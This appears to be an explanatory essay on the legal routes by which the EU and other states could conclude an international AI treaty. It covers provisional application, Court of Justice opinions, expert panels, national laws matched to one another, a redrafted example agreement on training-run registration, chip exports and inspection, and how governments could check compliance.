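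The agreement has applied since 1 May. Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the Council's decision and to suspend it in the meantime. The Court rejected the request for suspension in September because Poland had not shown a risk of serious and irreparable damage, according to its *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s application* (2026). The main case continues. The trade rules, negotiated for more than 25 years, took effect within four months of the Council's approval, although no national parliament in the EU had ratified them and the European Parliament had not yet consented.

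That speed is also the main complaint against the method. Parliament's resolution notes that the Council's 1999 mandate was for an agreement that national parliaments would ratify, and that the Council reaffirmed in 2018 that the Mercosur agreement would stay mixed. An article on Verfassungsblog (2026), a constitutional law site, argues that the Court is unlikely to derail the agreement because its earlier rulings already dealt with the main points. Even if the split is lawful, governments that feel outmanoeuvred may be less willing to approve the next treaty.

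Provisional application can last for decades. Members applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, and it governed much of world trade throughout. The US Congress never ratified it. But governments had to follow many of its rules only as far as their existing laws allowed, so some old protectionist laws survived for years.

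An American president could use similar wording to apply an AI treaty provisionally, within his existing powers, while Congress considered a statute. A party can usually end provisional application by giving notice that it will not join. Russia did this in 2009 with the Energy Charter Treaty, which it had signed but never ratified. Arbitrators later held that the treaty had bound Russia before it gave notice, and ordered it to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of Yukos.

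### Asking the judges before signature

A request to the Court of Justice can expose a legal fault while negotiators can still correct it. This worked well for the European Economic Area. After the Court objected to the planned joint court, the founders dropped it and signed the agreement less than five months later, in May 1992. They could give up the joint court because their main aim was a shared market.

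An early request about the tribunal in the example agreement would also show the other parties that the EU's own lawyers doubted the clause. China might then offer nothing in return for a clause that the EU could soon have to withdraw.

Opponents can use the same procedure to delay a treaty. The Court may not answer the European Parliament's questions about Mercosur until early 2028, about two years after the request, according to MercoPress' *EU-Mercosur deal, six months on* (2026). The EU can apply its part of a treaty provisionally while it waits, but it would have to withdraw if the answer were unfavourable. Under an AI agreement, a partner that had already let inspectors into its laboratories could not take back what they had learned.

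### Less for a tribunal to decide

Governments can also keep the outside body and give it a smaller task. Under the Paris Agreement, experts review each country's reports, and a committee helps countries comply in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" manner. Neither body can impose a binding interpretation of EU law, so neither threatens that law's autonomy. But they also pose little threat to countries that break the rules. By the deadline of February 2025, only about a dozen of the agreement's 195 parties had submitted the new targets that were due.

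A body that only establishes facts is more useful when governments dispute what happened. From 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sent fact-finding teams to investigate attacks in Syria. The teams could report whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who was responsible. In June 2018 member states voted, over Russia's opposition, to let the organisation identify the perpetrators. The narrow mandate was easier to agree on, and the evidence the teams had collected was still available when the mandate grew.

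Conciliation goes further, because conciliators propose a settlement, though the parties may refuse it. The United Nations' *Annex V. Conciliation* sets out the procedure under the law of the sea convention and lets each state nominate four people to a standing list of conciliators. Timor-Leste used the procedure against Australia in April 2016, after Australia excluded disputes over sea boundaries from binding judgment. Australia first contested the commission's authority, then negotiated, and the two countries signed a boundary treaty in March 2018. China refused to appear in the Philippines' arbitration, so this approach depends on how much a government minds being seen to refuse.

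In an AI treaty, the main question of fact would be whether a training run had crossed the registration threshold without being declared. A panel of experts could estimate this from chip counts, electricity use and developers' records, but it would still need a rule for difficult cases, such as two shorter runs on the same model. If the panel invented that rule, it would be interpreting the treaty, and perhaps EU law. An annex should therefore set out the calculation in advance.

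The cheapest limit is to exclude disputes between EU members, which a treaty could combine with a stronger tribunal.

### Beginning with the states that host frontier developers

An agreement among a few states needs approval from fewer parliaments. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in July 1963, after years of failed talks about a wider ban. They signed it on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September, and it took effect on 10 October. It was open to every state, and more than 100 have joined.

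The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, partly because the sides could not agree on how many inspections a ban on them would require. France and China did not join, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The three original parties, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, also kept a veto over amendments.

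An AI agreement between the United States and China alone would avoid EU law and cover nearly all frontier developers. American and Chinese law would still limit it, and European governments could later join only on terms they had not written. If the founders wanted to include France, the home of Mistral, from the start, France could promise little about testing or chip exports without EU authorisation, which the Commission would have to propose under Case C-24/20.

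A group chosen by where developers are based would also omit countries that clause 3 depends on. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. China would not accept Taiwan as a state party. But Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a separate customs territory, a month after China became a member, and an AI treaty might need a similar formula.

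### Matching national laws

Governments can agree informally on a rule and then each pass it as domestic law. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using material from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, including the United States, Russia and China. Its guidelines do not bind governments under international law, but members write them into their own export controls, so an exporter that ignores them can be prosecuted at home.

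A non-binding AI agreement would not need a US Senate vote or an opinion from the Court of Justice, but it would take national legislation to bind developers. The EU would still have to follow some internal procedures. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's signature of a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland because the Council had not approved it first.

The arrangement is weak when a member wants to make an exception. China joined the suppliers' group in 2004 and later agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan. The United States and others thought this broke the guidelines, while China said an earlier contract covered the reactors. Nobody could take the question to a tribunal, and China built the reactors. In 2008 the group itself made an exception for India, the country whose test had prompted its creation.

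If countries accepted one another's safety tests, developers could avoid repeating the same test in each country. Under a 1981 OECD decision, a chemical safety test done to agreed standards in one member country counts in all the others, and governments inspect the laboratories. For AI, regulators would first have to agree on what a good test is, which is harder than for chemicals because a test can miss a dangerous ability. A mistake by the laxest approved tester would also affect every country that accepted its results, though occasional repeat tests would limit that risk.

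### The example agreement redrafted

The redraft below combines these devices. Clauses 1 to 4 and 6 form a main treaty that the EU could join, without its member states if the Council agreed. Clause 5 becomes a protocol for states.

| Clause | New wording in outline | What happens to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Registration | Each party registers commercial training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Parties can lower the threshold by a special majority. The EU and its members are jointly liable if they cannot say who is responsible. | Full strength for commercial developers, once each party has legislated |
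| 2. Safety tests | A registered model needs a pass from an approved tester before release. Each party sets its pass mark above a common minimum and accepts the others' results, subject to random repeats. | Weakened, because a developer can choose the easiest tester |
| 3. Chip exports | Parties license all exports of advanced chips and refuse buyers who will not accept registration and inspection. | Nearly full strength, though each government decides on its own licences |
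| 4. Inspection | Domestic or EU inspectors check commercial sites. An international team repeats a random share of the checks and may enter at short notice. A government that refuses entry on security grounds must explain itself to all parties within two days. | Weakened, because governments can keep inspectors out |
| 5. Military uses | In a separate protocol, states promise a human decision before major operations and report the number and size of the registered models their forces have taken over. | Mostly lost, including tests and inspection of military models |
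| 6. Tribunal | Experts report within 14 days whether a party allowed an unregistered run. Parties then consult and may suspend chip licences. EU members may not use the procedure against one another. | Binding rulings and international orders to halt training are lost |

Clause 3 holds up well because it sets conditions for buyers instead of naming countries to cut off. The EU could probably treat it as ordinary trade policy and avoid the unanimous foreign policy decision that an embargo would need. Companies in outside countries could buy chips if they opened their data centres to inspectors, which would give those countries a reason to cooperate.

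Lowering the threshold would cause more argument. If the EU had 27 votes and the United States one, Washington would never let a simple majority decide. A rule like the one that brought the Paris Agreement into force could help. For example, a change might need approval from most of the parties, together hosting at least two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. That would protect the United States and China, but it would also give the United States, and possibly China, a veto over any lower threshold. Without such a rule, those two governments would probably insist on consensus, which would let any party block a change.

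Each party would promise to give one of its national regulators the power to halt a training run, and to use that power while the experts investigated. A company could challenge the order in its domestic courts, which should satisfy the Court of Justice and would avoid the problem that Medellín's case exposed in the United States. The EU and the United States would each need a new law to create this power. The regulator would also answer to the government under suspicion, which is the weakness that a tribunal was supposed to correct.

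The separate military protocol saves time only if other parties let the main treaty take effect first. If the United States refused to apply the main treaty until France and Germany had ratified the protocol, European parliaments would again control the timetable. Otherwise, ratification of the protocol might be delayed as long as that of the investment agreement with Singapore.

### Does a treaty without a court bind anyone?

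The objection to this redraft is that it would be binding in name only. A government could sign it and cheat. No tribunal could order the government to stop, and it could turn inspectors away by citing national security. GPPi made a similar point about the AI Convention, predicting that without credible ways to verify compliance, states would probably drift away from their commitments in practice.

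The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the best evidence for the objection. It bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union, one of the three states that held the treaty's official records, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining, and tens of thousands of people eventually worked in it. Other governments suspected this but could not prove it. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

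Other treaties have worked without a court that states had to obey. None of the three founders of the Partial Test Ban Treaty tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere after 1963. The treaty had no inspectors, but each government could detect the others' fallout. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, relies on reports, a compliance committee and restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty. It has ended about 99 per cent of the use of the chemicals it controls. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell within about two years.

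In both successful cases, outsiders could detect a violation from a distance, but in the Soviet case they could not. Large data centres are like the atmospheric tests in that satellites can see the buildings and their power supply. But nobody can tell from above whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, so a secret training run in a declared data centre would be more like the Soviet laboratories.

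By this comparison, the loss of the tribunal matters less than the exemption from inspection. Governments that had proof of a violation could suspend chip licences, which would quickly hurt a country that depends on imported chips. Without access, they would be left arguing over suspicions, as they were for two decades about Soviet germ weapons. Negotiators who could win only one concession from Washington and Beijing should therefore ask for a narrower security exemption in clause 4, for example one that lets a government cover screens and remove papers but never close a whole commercial site. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has rules of this kind, known as managed access.
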